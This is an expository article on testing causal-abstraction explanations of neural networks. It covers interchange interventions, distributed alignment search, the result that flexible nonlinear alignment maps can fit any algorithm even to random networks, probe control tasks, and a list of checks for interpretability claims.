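Suppose a researcher proposes that a network follows an algorithm that computes an intermediate value V before answering. To test this, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the part of the hidden state that supposedly contains V. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, and overwrites the same part with the recorded numbers. This is called an interchange intervention. If the proposal is right, the network should give the answer that the algorithm produces when V comes from the source and everything else comes from the base. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network gives that answer. An algorithm that correctly predicts the network's answers under interventions on all its variables is called a causal abstraction of the network.

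Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network with two hidden units computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1:

h₁ = cos 20° · p − sin 20° · q

h₂ = sin 20° · p + cos 20° · q

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
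| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The proposed algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them. If h₁ contains p, copying h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the answer "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network answers "false".

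The algorithm is right, but the researcher looked for p in the wrong place. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates, y₁ = p and y₂ = q. Copying y₁ and rotating the result forward gives 0.08, so the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Only this one of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ fails, so the wrong alignment, without the rotation, still has an accuracy of 15/16, or 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "true" for only four of the 16 swaps, and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

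In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search. They choose how many coordinates k each variable gets and train an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the hidden state but not stretch it. For one variable, the new hidden state is

h_new = R⁻¹ · (the first k coordinates of R·h_source, followed by the remaining coordinates of R·h_base).

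Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Feucht and colleagues used a similar search to find the sum that Llama 3.1 8B computes for questions about months.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The table shows the accuracy of the learned rotations for a network with 16 units per layer. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

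| What the network supposedly stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three algorithms solve the task, but only the first fits the network perfectly, and only in layer 1. In that layer, alignments with groups of individual units scored at most 0.73 without a rotation.

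A description can reach perfect accuracy in a test and still be wrong. Geiger and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They found a subspace that seemed to store, with 100% accuracy, whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". A second rotation then split this subspace into separate representations of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The model was storing the words rather than the relation between them. Sun and Toneva therefore treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation.

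### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an arbitrary invertible function replaces the rotation. They call this function an alignment map. It recodes the hidden state, the researcher swaps some of the new coordinates, and the inverse function turns the result back into a hidden state. They proved that for any algorithm and any network there is an alignment map that makes every swap come out as predicted, provided that:

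- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can
- no two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer
- at every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that Transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition if they compute with unlimited precision.

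The "p and q" network illustrates the proof. If we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, the alignment map can recode the hidden state for input k as (k, k). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the first can represent any variable we choose. Copying the first coordinate from input 4 into a run on input 2 gives (4, 2), a code that no input produces. The inverse map must turn this code into some hidden state, and the map's designer can choose which one.

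| Algorithm | Stored value V | Final step | Prediction for (4, 2) | A suitable hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | V and q | True | (1, 1), since 1 + 1 − 1.8 > 0 |
| B | Whether p and q differ | p and not V | False | (0.5, 0.5), since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.8 < 0 |

Both algorithms compute "p and q", and both now pass the test on the same network. The two cases differ only in the entries of the inverse map, which works as a lookup table of the answers each algorithm requires. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough codes and hidden states because there are more real numbers than possible inputs.

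Like Yun and colleagues' proof of universal approximation, this proof shows only that a suitable function exists. It does not show that anyone could find the function from a limited number of examples, or that a function found this way would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores on random models

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. The nonlinear ones were reversible networks, whose layers can be undone exactly. On the equality task, with a ten-layer map, both algorithms about equality fitted almost perfectly at all three layers of the network. The pattern in the table of linear results disappeared, so the map no longer showed where the network stores the equalities. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights.

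Sutter and colleagues' main experiment used indirect object identification, which Sun and Toneva also tested. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the names appear in the order ABAB ("John and Mary … John gave the drink to Mary") or ABBA ("John and Mary … Mary gave the drink to John"). They looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with their random versions.

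The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

| Alignment map | Accuracy during training of the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Eight layers | Nearly perfect from random weights onwards |
| Four layers | High, with a dip around step 1,000 |
| One or two layers | Reaches 100% later in training |
| Linear | Follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect at the end |

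The eight-layer map's score does not indicate whether the model has learned anything. The complexity of the simplest map that succeeds is much more informative, because it changes as the model learns. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Geiger and colleagues had already found that rotations could gain accuracy on a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

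The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, so they had not learned a general rule about the order of names. On the equality task, no map, including the ten-layer one, did better than guessing for the algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, since the hidden states seem to identify the object.

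### Choosing how flexible the map may be

A linear map may miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly, such as the positions that Csordás and colleagues' recurrent network stored in concentric shells, while a more flexible map may find a variable only because the map does the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. They recommend using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise comparing a map's accuracy with its complexity.

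Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the most detailed reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements any computation. They accept the theorem and agree that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with untried inputs or after further training. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, we can expect the same method to work for arrows pointing up and down, but we could expect nothing about arrows if the child used a lookup table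 for shapes and faces.

The experiment with new names supports this reply, because the map that seemed perfect failed when the names changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task. Their claim that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn is weaker, because this seems to be true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. Eight layers were enough for indirect object identification.

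They also note that nobody has yet shown that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. They count circles and other shapes in small subspaces as linear. Researchers may therefore have missed little so far by using only linear maps, although they are unlikely to find exceptions if they search mostly with linear maps.

Nonlinearity does not by itself make a description unfaithful. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider representations in which each variable of a description has its own block of coordinates. They prove that any invertible recoding within the blocks, however nonlinear, preserves every valid description of this kind. Moving coordinates also preserves them, if one keeps track of where the coordinates go. Every other recoding breaks at least one valid description. For example, if x₁ and x₂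 are separate variables, recoding them as (XOR(x₁, x₂), x₂) loses no information, but the intervention "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", whose effect depends on the current state. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof puts the whole input into every coordinate, which is an extreme form of mixing variables. A rule against mixing would exclude this map, but applying the rule requires first knowing which coordinates belong together.

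Deriving a description from the model's weights largely avoids the choice. For instance, the variables of a D-RASP program connect to the hidden states through matrices from the model itself, so there is no separately trained map that could solve the task.

### Probes and models that describe activations

A nonlinear probe raises the same problem as a nonlinear alignment map, because it may compute the feature itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. The hidden states cannot represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Multilayer probes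 were barely better than linear ones at parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels, so their high accuracy was weaker evidence about the model.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts have since applied control tasks to causal abstraction. However, testing a probe on random labels can only show whether it memorises labels, not whether it computes the property itself. In Othello-GPT, for example, a small nonlinear probe could compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, yet be too small to memorise random labels. The probe would have high selectivity even if the model had never computed the colour.

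Language models trained to describe activations in words are even more flexible. In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, researchers insert one model's hidden states into a second model and train the second to answer questions about them. The second model can describe features that nobody thought to label. But if the hidden states preserve the whole prompt, as the theorem assumes, the second model can also recover the prompt and compute the answer itself. Millicent Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that the second model could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the first model's hidden states, and that its descriptions often reflected information already stored in the second model. A stricter test would use questions that the two models answer differently, such as questions about a false fact that only the first model has learned.

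### Checks for any claimed description

The following checks apply to alignment maps, probes and trained readers alike:

- Repeat the whole analysis on untrained models, including the training of the map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. If B randomised networks yield r scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1). With 99 random networks that all score lower, it is 0.01. For indirect object identification with an eight-layer map, the random networks would score as high as the trained one, and the claim would fail.
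- Try a trained model that cannot do the task. If the algorithm fits equally well, the map is probably supplying it. A model may also compute the intermediate variable correctly and fail at a later step, so this check is less decisive than the first.
- Test on inputs with new content, such as new names, and not just on new sentences made from familiar parts. It also helps to see where the failures fall. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found subsets of inputs on which a proposed algorithm was nearly perfect although its overall accuracy was lower, which suggests that an algorithm can be right for some inputs and wrong for others.
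- Intervene on the parts of the model that the description leaves out, as well as on those it mentions. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, planted six kinds of subtle error in descriptions of small simulated systems. Interchange-intervention accuracy, which looks only at the final output, detected two of them. A measure that also checked intermediate variables and disturbed the omitted parts detected all six, but missed two when the researchers left the omitted parts alone. It does not rule out overcomplicated maps. Rare errors also require many trials. If a description is wrong in 1% of cases, it takes about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing a single failure.
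- Report the map's complexity beside its accuracy, preferably for a series of maps from single units through rotations to networks with one, two, four and eight layers. A claim that an algorithm fits with 100% accuracy means little without this information. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the same score required eight layers before training and only one or two near the end.
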